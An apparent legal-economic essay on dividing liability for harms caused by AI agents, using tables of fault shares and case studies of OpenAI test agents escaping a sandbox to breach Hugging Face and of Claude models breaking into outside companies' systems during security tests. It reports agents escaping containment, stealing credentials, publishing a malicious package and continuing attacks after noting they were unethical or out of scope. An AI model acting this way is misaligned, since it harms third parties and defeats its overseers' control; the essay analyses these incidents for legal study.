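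If the user joins the developer and scaffold maker in the agreement, each precaution saves the group $15,000, so all three take one. If the victim can join too, all four take a precaution. Dillbary's bystanders would also split the $60 if they could bargain easily.

A stranger can't bargain with the other parties over precautions. Suppose the agent deletes the records of a clinic's patient who never knew the agent existed. Each upstream precaution would have been worth $5,000 to someone bearing a quarter of the loss, but the patient had no chance to pay for one. Weil and Arnold therefore recommend giving developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to allocate liability by contract, except for harm to third parties.

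Even customers can bargain well only if they understand the risks. Shavell shows that if they can see how risky each seller's product is, they will pay less for the dangerous ones, so sellers will take proper care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, a careful seller can't charge more than its careless competitors, and liability becomes necessary. If they underestimate the average, a negligence rule will make sellers careful, but customers will still buy too much. Strict liability corrects both the carelessness and the overbuying. Someone who buys an agent after watching a demonstration can't know how often it deletes things on a guess, so the cases with poor information seem more realistic. Weil and Arnold expect transparency requirements and outside evaluations to help companies make better contracts.

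### How well the model fits agents

The table gives the expected loss each party avoids by spending $8,000. A party invests if the figure is above $8,000. In the negligence rows, courts are accurate and every other party that can pay is careful. For the contract, the figures for the developer and the scaffold maker are their joint savings from each precaution.

| Rule and situation | Developer | Scaffold maker | User | Victim | Who invests |
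|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quarters, everyone can pay | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Nobody |
| Developer bears the whole loss | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | Developer |
| Negligence, everyone can pay | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | All four |
| Fixed quarters, several liability; scaffold maker and user cannot pay | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $15,000 | Victim |
| Fixed quarters, joint and several liability; scaffold maker and user cannot pay | $15,000 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | Developer |
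| Fixed quarters, reallocation; scaffold maker and user cannot pay | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | Developer and victim |
| Negligence, joint and several liability; scaffold maker and user cannot pay | $80,000 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | Developer and victim |
| Fixed quarters, contract between developer and scaffold maker | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Developer and scaffold maker |

The assumption of equal costs is one of the less realistic ones. A developer can improve a model once for all its customers, while users have to check their instructions every time. If better training costs $8 million and protects 10,000 similar deployments, it costs only $800 per deployment, and even a developer that bears just a quarter of the losses would find it worthwhile. Dilution is therefore probably a smaller problem for large developers than it appears in the table.

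The precautions may also interfere with one another. If a scaffold asks for approval too often, users may start approving everything, and the 2-point reduction disappears. A more reliable model could similarly make users less watchful. In practice, nobody knows the probabilities very well, so a developer may be unable to tell whether its precaution is worth $20,000 or $2,000.

The largest problem is the unsettled standard of due care. In the negligence rows, all the parties know in advance that the $8,000 precaution will satisfy a court. Drivers have speed limits and a century of verdicts to guide them, but Weil and Arnold describe AI as a field where best practices are still developing. A developer that expects a jury to give it 25% of the fault whether or not it trains the model to check before deleting has the same incentives as in the first row of the table. If it expects visible safeguards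 to impress jurors, it may buy those instead, whether or not they prevent accidents. A trial may also take place years after deployment. By then, an approval step that few scaffolds had at deployment may be standard, and jurors could blame a company for leaving it out.

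## The Hugging Face breach: one company upstream and the victim's own security

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had trained the models, built the test environment and set the task, so it was developer, scaffold maker and user at once. That removes most of the argument about how to split fault among those three roles. The open question is how much of the loss should stay with Hugging Face, whose systems had flaws, and with the companies and people whose software and accounts the agents used to get there.

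### The intrusion and the warnings before it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) explained in a July post that it had left off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment with no internet access except through a service that fetches software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog, to provide that service.

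According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, agents in training began using Artifactory in May to leave messages for one another, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed at about that time. On June 27 a monitoring alert led staff to more of this activity, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after Artifactory crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, applied fixes, told JFrog about the flaw on July 6 and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

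The next day agents began getting out again through a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset there, and between July 11 and 13 they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of the system to gaining administrator access across several clusters of machines. They also copied four private code repositories. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says there were about 700 agents, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

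Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still didn't know whose agents were involved. It had first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used a freely downloadable model on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI identified whose agents they were on July 20 and announced it the next day.

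The precautions in the last column below are inferences from the two companies' accounts, and no court has ruled on any of them.

| Party | Part in the breach | What it might have done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ran the test without the usual filters and resumed it on July 7 | Kept the tests off until it understood what the agents had been doing since May |
| JFrog | Made the package software, which had unknown flaws | Found the flaws sooner |
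| Owners of exposed accounts | Left working credentials in public | Replaced the credentials |
| Operator of an app on Modal, a cloud service | Ran an app without a login, which an agent took over | Required a login |
| Hugging Face | Processed uploaded files on machines from which an intruder could reach others | Isolated those machines and responded faster at the weekend |

### What Hugging Face could recover

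Hugging Face is not known to have sued. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Suppose that responding to the breach cost Hugging Face $2,000,000, and that a jury assigned 80% of the fault to OpenAI, 5% to JFrog, 5% to the account owners and the app's operator, and 10% to Hugging Face.

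In a negligence claim under California law, Hugging Face would bear its own 10% of the loss and could collect the other $1,800,000 from OpenAI, because the loss is economic. In a state with several liability, OpenAI would owe $1,600,000, and Hugging Face would have to pursue JFrog and a few strangers for the remaining $200,000. In Alabama, Hugging Face would recover nothing, because the state keeps contributory negligence.

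If the breach were an intentional tort, Hugging Face could collect the full $2,000,000 under the traditional rule, which doesn't let a deliberate wrongdoer reduce the damages by citing the victim's carelessness. The Supreme Court of California relied on this tradition in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020). A jury had assigned 40% of the fault to a man who died after a struggle with sheriff's deputies, and 20% to a deputy who had committed battery against him. The court refused to let the deputy use the state's several-liability statute to pay only a fraction of the non-economic damages. Other states don't follow the traditional rule. In *Blazovic v. Andrich* (1991), New Jersey's highest court allowed a jury to weigh the carelessness of a man beaten in a restaurant parking lot against the fault of the people who beat him.

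Hugging Face might also struggle to recover much of its loss in negligence, because that loss is probably staff time and specialists' fees, and courts often refuse to award purely financial losses in negligence. California's highest court refused in 2019, when businesses near a huge gas leak sued for lost income. Hugging Face could reply that the agents damaged its systems and that this is a kind of property damage, but it might prefer a claim based on computer intrusion. The federal and Californian hacking statutes both let victims recover the cost of investigating a break-in, but claims under them require proof of a guilty state of mind.

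### Whose intent counts

A central provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 so that the provision wouldn't cover people who access a system by mistake. A victim can sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. The provision doesn't require malice, so Delangue's remark doesn't settle the matter.

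The nearest precedent is probably *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access, not the damage. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, while nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says "The models were told to hack", but not to break into another company's servers. Telling them to attack OpenAI's own test targets did not amount to telling them to access anything without permission.

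Hugging Face could also sue for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, which courts have extended to computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent emails criticizing Intel to thousands of its staff, and the Supreme Court of California found no trespass because the messages neither damaged nor impaired Intel's computers. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, so it should be able to show such harm. Intent is harder to prove. Under the traditional definition, a defendant intends interference if they act in order to cause it or know that it is substantially certain to follow.

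By July 7, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over the software meant to contain them. Resuming the tests after that looks like negligence, and perhaps recklessness, but knowing that agents might escape is very different from being nearly certain that they would attack an outside company. The argument would be stronger after a second breach of the same kind, because OpenAI now knows what such agents do once they get out.

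Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, takes a harder line in a suit it filed on September 29. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness." Willful blindness generally means that someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's account describes people who each saw part of the problem and misjudged it, but OpenAI is the defendant, and internal messages could contradict its account.

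LASST also alleges that the agents acted knowingly. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the evidence, which includes a finding by the AI evaluator METR that some agents, in their reasoning, described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that while breaking into another company to finish an assignment, a court might well hold the employer liable for an intentional tort. But no settled rule attributes an agent's reasoning to its developer. Such a rule would turn many agent intrusions into intentional torts, however careful the developer had been, and courts would no longer reduce victims' damages for weak security.

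LASST also relies on a California statute, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. But a claimant under the state's hacking law must still prove that the defendant acted "knowingly and without permission". On the facts now public, negligence seems the most likely basis for liability, so a defendant could argue that Hugging Face's own security was partly at fault.

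### A weak password and an unknown flaw

Most of the law on data breaches comes from customers and regulators suing the company that lost the data. A company can't excuse poor security simply by showing that a criminal exploited it. After hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group three times in 2008 and 2009, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that one hotel's system used "micros", part of the software maker's name, as both username and password. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead in 2015. In 2017, hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw about two months after a fix became available.

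Changing a default password costs almost nothing, and installing a published fix usually costs much less than a breach. Hugging Face could not install a fix for a flaw that nobody had reported, so the flaw alone doesn't show a lack of due care. A jury would do better to ask how far an intruder should have been able to get after exploiting it. Hugging Face's business is handling files that strangers upload, so it should expect some to be hostile. It could have isolated the machines that open those files from anything valuable, and searched its public datasets for working credentials.

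The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since tightened controls on its clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI would like a jury to hear about those changes, but American evidence rules generally don't allow later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness. Hugging Face also caught the agents before OpenAI had traced them to its own test, so a 10% share of the fault seems somewhat high for Hugging Face.

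The standard of security expected of victims will rise, however. OpenAI argues that organizations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. A company that suffers a similar break-in in 2027 will find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected hundreds of cooperating agents. This is slightly uncomfortable, since a developer's accidents would help establish how much its next victim should have spent on defense.

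If one of the five customers whose datasets the agents accessed sued OpenAI, Hugging Face's carelessness would not count as the customer's own fault. The customer could also sue Hugging Face, so the same security lapse could cost Hugging Face money both as a claimant and as a defendant.

### The companies in between

JFrog made Artifactory, the software through which the agents escaped, but it would probably not have to pay much. It learned of one flaw on July 6, and two days later agents began using another. Artifactory is also a tool for storing and fetching packages, and OpenAI chose to use it to contain models that it had trained to be persistent and was testing without the usual filters. A buyer who uses a product for a much more dangerous job than it was made for has a weak claim against its maker. The federal hacking statute also bars civil claims under it for negligent software design.

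The agents also used one account on each of four other services. They stored stolen credentials and other material in one and relayed traffic through another, while the other two played no part in breaking into Hugging Face. Should people who leave a credential in public be liable for what an intruder does with it? California's courts faced a similar question about car keys. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the state's highest court held that a driver who left the key in the ignition was not liable to someone whom the thief then injured. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, the court upheld a verdict against people who had left a heavy truck overnight in a rough part of town with the key inside. An exposed password for a storage account is more like the car, while an unprotected app that an intruder can use to attack others may be closer to the truck.

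Causation would often defeat these claims anyway. The agents also used public screenshot tools, text-sharing sites and other free services, so they would probably have stored their files elsewhere if one account owner had changed a password. If so, that owner's failure to change it was not a but-for cause of the harm. The platforms have a better defense. Modal confirmed that the agents had compromised only one customer's app, not its platform, and OpenAI found no harm to the storage service beyond the use of one user's account.

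Even so, OpenAI would have a reason to blame all of them in a state that has several liability and lets juries assign fault to people who are not in court. Each 5% of the fault assigned to an unidentified account owner would be $100,000 that Hugging Face could never collect.

### What a discount for weak security would change

Cutting a careless victim's damages should encourage companies to protect themselves, but the effect is probably small because most hackers are criminals whom the victim will never find. Suppose such criminals cause nine-tenths of a company's expected losses and the agents of solvent developers cause one-tenth. The $8,000 precaution from the earlier example prevents $20,000 in expected losses. Even if developers always paid in full, the precaution would save the company $18,000, so the company would buy it anyway. If the company skipped the precaution, a 20% discount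 on its claims against developers would cost it another $2,000.

The effect on developers depends on how juries use the discount. If they apply it only to careless victims, a developer still expects to pay careful victims in full. But every break-in reveals a weakness that may look obvious in hindsight. If juries took 20% off every award, a precaution that prevents $20,000 of losses would save the developer only $16,000, so the developer would skip it if it cost $18,000. Containing a test also protects every company that the agents might otherwise reach, whereas each potential target has to buy its own defenses. It therefore makes sense to reserve the discount for obvious lapses that are cheap to fix, such as default passwords and updates left uninstalled for months.

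California objects to shifting these costs at all. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that people who rely on connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. LASST raises a similar objection to a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defense an immediate priority. The objection is strongest for defenses that a company would need only because of such experiments, and weaker for a decent password, which the company needs anyway.

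### The legal response so far

State officials acted first. On August 3, Iowa and 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). On August 24, Alabama, a member of the group, announced a subpoena to find out whether the company had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30.

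California's frontier AI law was little help. According to KQED, it requires developers to report to the state only safety incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

On November 16, Bonta sued in *People v. OpenAI Foundation* over this breach and later discoveries. He calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state alleges, according to Xinhua, that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. OpenAI replied that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face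 hack*).

Bonta brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law, restitution, and any profits from the violations. Restitution would return money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, so it would not reimburse Hugging Face for the cost of responding to the breach. A court could grant any of these remedies without deciding how careful Hugging Face had been.

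The private suits won't assign percentages of fault either. LASST seeks an injunction and no damages, and it bases its right to sue on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not. In November, four nonprofits cited the breach in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX that also seeks only court orders. A jury will divide the fault for this breach only if Hugging Face, one of its customers or another injured company asks for damages. The federal hacking statute gives a victim two years from the intrusion or the discovery of the damage, so Hugging Face has until about July 2028 to sue under it.

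## Claude in a third-party test environment: splitting fault between model, scaffold and prompt

OpenAI was developer, scaffold maker and user in the Hugging Face breach, so a jury would not have to divide fault among those roles. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, the roles were split between two companies. Anthropic had trained the Claude models and written their prompt, while Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, had built the environment in which they ran. Anthropic at first mostly blamed the environment, but six weeks later it also found serious fault with the models. If a victim sued, that change could shift a good deal of the damages from Irregular to Anthropic.

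### Seven runs that reached real systems

Anthropic searched its own security tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, a model broke into the real systems of an outside organization. The six runs involved three organizations. In each run, the model had to find hidden information on a target machine in a made-up scenario, an exercise known as capture the flag. Anthropic's prompt told the model it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

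Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. When the model couldn't finish the exercise inside the environment, it found the real company online and took credentials and several hundred rows of data.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its own credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's database.

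In the remaining run, the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while an unreleased research model was still working on it. The model searched for the target online, scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognizing that the company was real.

The search had missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, explains that staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but a mistake in Anthropic's own test software kept the command for ending the task from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also entered an outsider's machine and read one person's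 private information. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### What each company could have done

No court has ruled on any of the points below, and the last column is a judgment about relative cost.

| Link | What went wrong | Missing precaution | Who could have taken it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Models kept attacking despite signs that the targets were real | Train models to stop when a task is impossible or a target may be real | Anthropic |
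| Network | The environment had an open path to the internet | Test every connection before each exercise | Irregular |
| Prompt | It denied that there was internet access and set no limits on where to look | List the permitted systems and forbid all others | Anthropic |
| Way to stop | Targets disappeared, and in one case the stop command failed | Check that the task is solvable and that the model can end it | Irregular for the task, Anthropic for the command |
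| Monitoring | Neither company noticed the break-ins for months | Alert a person when a model reaches the internet | Probably Irregular for network traffic, Anthropic for the models' reasoning |
| Victims' security | Some systems had weak passwords or no login | Set strong passwords and require logins | Each victim |

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. That makes Irregular look like the least-cost avoider of the economic model, since one check of the network would have made every other precaution unnecessary. Irregular could also have searched for the name it gave the fictional company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm believed the name belonged to nobody and attributes the mistake to human oversight.

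But Anthropic could also have listed the permitted systems in the prompt, which would have taken almost no effort. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had finished. Since August it has asked its testing partners to check before every test that the environment is sealed, to monitor runs live, and to write limits as instructions, so that a prompt tells the model not to access the internet instead of telling it that it can't.

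An early alert from live monitoring would probably have given someone hours to intervene. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 of 1,881 but did not publish its package until about action 1,400.

The victims' weak passwords were an obvious and easily avoided lapse, so a discount makes sense, as with Hugging Face. The security company made a different kind of mistake. Its scanner was built to install suspicious packages, so the company had every reason to keep valuable credentials where the scanner couldn't access them.

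### The July account

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is a scaffold, and an alignment failure is one in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic pointed out that the prompt had ruled out internet access and that test environments often contain realistic details, so a target's realism was weak evidence that it was real. It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. The research model had stopped on its own, which Anthropic cautiously took as a sign that newer models behaved better.

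Some facts in the same account did not fit this view well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then argued that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the company was real, but carried on attacking.

### What the later tests found

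In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them only on what the models wrote. It now found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, reading evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when that could cause harm.

Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model partway through a recorded run, often after editing what it has just read, and count how often it takes the same step. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from its run separately. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning during the run had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, or about 1% of the time. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, so simple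 ignorance is a poor explanation for what it did.

Researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its conduct barely changed, and it still acted outside its environment about 45% of the time. Stating explicitly that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing.

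It is unclear whether a better prompt would have stopped Mythos 5. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the model had worked for three more turns. A limit in the original prompt would have been more than a thousand actions old by the time the model published its package, so it may have had less effect by then. Such a limit might have kept the model from starting on its plan, but the replays can't test this because they begin partway through.

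The prompt looks much more important in the Opus 4.7 incident. Opus 4.7 usually said it was authorized to attack the real company because the exercise network could reach the company and the names matched. In unedited replays, it acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time. A record showing the company was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was read-only. A direct note from the operator cut the figure to zero.

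The research model might have stopped if it had been given a way out. When researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment failed, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. But its original decision to back away from the real company, which seemed like good news in July, may have been luck. When researchers restarted the model from that point, it backed away again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

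A defense lawyer would attack these results because the replays begin with a record of the model already misbehaving, which may encourage it to continue, and because other AI models did most of the grading. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found hints of doubts that the model had not written down, but considers those hints inconclusive.

### Whether a safer model would have prevented the loss

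To hold Anthropic liable for careless training, a victim would have to show that better training would probably have prevented the loss. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, and counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

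If those rates held in real life, using Opus 5 instead of Mythos 5 would have avoided 51 of every 82 harmful runs, or about 62%, which is above the 50% that courts usually require. But due care depends on what Anthropic could have done at the time, and Opus 5 came later. Opus 4.8, apparently an earlier model than Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions in 39% of runs. Using it would have avoided about 52% of the harmful runs, just above the threshold.

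The figures don't really support a calculation this precise. An automated tester was trying to provoke harmful behavior, and nobody knows how often real tasks create the same conditions. In every harmful run, the model had described some part of the scenario as fake, which was correct in the simulation. Newer models may also do better partly because they recognize tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from training or from recognizing tests. If it comes from recognizing tests, the simulation is weak evidence that a safer model was possible.

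The same article describes an incident in the institute's own tests that seems better evidence against the model. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a hidden connection can't explain what it did.

For a claimant, the most useful finding is about how Anthropic chose which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. The first version's training included exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second version's training left these exercises out and penalized unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it although its alignment tests showed a small decline, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake and thinks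 it probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

People made that choice, so a jury can assess it in a way that it can't assess a model's character. Proving that the choice caused the loss would be harder. According to Anthropic, both versions misbehaved in similar ways at slightly different rates, so the rejected version might have published the package too. In a later experiment, training on more of these exercises lowered a model's average score for biased reasoning to about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But when Anthropic made its decision, it had only early versions of a few such exercises and some weak evidence that they made models lazy.

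### Dividing the same loss twice

Suppose the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered lost $1,000,000 and sued both Anthropic and Irregular. A jury would divide fault using the Restatement's two factors, each party's risky conduct and that conduct's causal connection to the harm. The jury couldn't assign the model a share of fault. A finding that the model was reckless wouldn't make Anthropic reckless, but it would be relevant to how carefully Anthropic trained and tested the model.

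Based on the July account, Irregular's open network has the strongest connection to the harm, though neither company knew the network was open. Anthropic is at fault for writing a false prompt that set no limits, and for failing to check or monitor the environment. Its training of the model looks like a minor cause, because the model seems to have made an understandable mistake. A jury might assign 40% of the fault to Irregular, 50% to Anthropic and 10% to the victim. All the percentages in this example are invented.

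The later account changes both factors for the training. Anthropic had already described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its earlier models, so it knew something about the risk. The causal connection is also stronger, because Mythos 5 kept going after better evidence should have stopped it. If the jury therefore raises the training from 10 points to 50 and changes nothing else, the points add up to 140, and dividing each score by 140 gives the new shares.

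| Source of fault | Party | Share on the July account | Points on the later account | Share on the later account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Anthropic | 10% | 50 | about 36% |
| Prompt | Anthropic | 20% | 20 | about 14% |
| Anthropic's checks and monitoring | Anthropic | 20% | 20 | about 14% |
| Network setup and monitoring | Irregular | 40% | 40 | about 29% |
| Exposed credentials | Victim | 10% | 10 | about 7% |

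Under several liability, Irregular now owes about $286,000 instead of $400,000, although there is no new evidence about its conduct. Anthropic owes about $643,000 instead of $500,000, and the victim collects about $29,000 more in total. Under joint and several liability, the new finding would mainly affect the contribution claim between the two companies. An indemnity clause in a contract between them could override the split between the two.

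Fifty points may be too many for the training. Companies run such tests in sealed environments because they don't yet know how a model will behave. Leaving the network open was careless precisely because the model might misbehave, so Irregular can't easily call the misbehavior a surprise. CyberScoop also reports that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in breaches linked to Irregular's test environments, and that Irregular said it had "unintentionally" made internet access available. If models from two developers went wrong there, the environment probably deserves a large share of the blame. A jury that accepted this might raise the training's share only to 30 points, leaving Irregular with a third of the fault.

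Each victim suffered its own loss, so a jury would divide the fault for each incident separately. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the later findings mostly count against the prompt, since one clear prohibition stopped the model every time. Anthropic wrote that prompt, so it would pay either way. If an independent user like the bookkeeper in the earlier example had written it, the same tests could have cost that user a great deal. In the Opus 4.6 incident, the model tried to stop eight times, which moves blame from its training to the broken stop command. Anthropic was responsible for both, so the amount it owes would hardly change.

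### Who should investigate

It is fairly easy to prove that a network was open, but proving the models' fault required training records, tools for examining the models' internal activity, and repeated experiments with the models, including one model that Anthropic had never released. Irregular would have wanted this evidence to reduce its share of the fault, but it couldn't have produced most of it alone. If Anthropic had stopped investigating in July, a jury would probably have heard something close to the July account, and Irregular would probably have paid more.

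*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: factors in the system itself, such as its training data; factors in its surroundings, such as malicious instructions planted for the agent to find; and errors of understanding, such as misreading a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation, access to the system and information about its tools. Much of this is sensitive and rarely becomes public.

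The answer also affects which precaution a court should expect. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. If it acted deliberately, it would get around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection. A court could fairly blame a scaffold maker for leaving out the filter in the first case, but much less so in the second.

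Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing findings that hurt its own position, along with the full Mythos 5 transcript. But it chose the questions, the tests and the graders, and its first search missed an incident. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained to Anthropic's chief executive on September 2 that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. He also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. A jury would need those answers to divide the blame for months of missed warnings between Anthropic and Irregular.

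A developer that investigates itself also takes a legal risk. American courts generally let a claimant use a company's own statements against it, and many admit its investigation of an accident even when they exclude evidence of the repairs that followed. Anthropic's statement that dropping the training exercises was a mistake would be very useful to a claimant. Another developer might conclude that it should investigate less, or have its lawyers run the inquiry so that the results stay confidential.

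Irregular is no better placed to lead an inquiry, since it is also a potential defendant and Anthropic is its customer. Outsiders can sometimes recover part of the record. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) describes how someone outside both companies correctly identified the package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. But such investigation reveals little about a model's training.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets transcripts from beyond the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR is not known to have published any findings by early December. According to The Decoder, METR says such an inquiry needs, among other things, to run every model involved, reconstruct the incidents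 from complete transcripts and interview staff. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months.

An outside reviewer can have access to a company's systems without controlling what gets published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one of Anthropic's safety documents for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that this raised questions about independence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though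 METR was free to disclose that it had done so. Readers of a safety assessment may be able to tolerate such terms, but a scaffold maker facing a $400,000 bill should not have to accept a conclusion whose evidence it can't examine.

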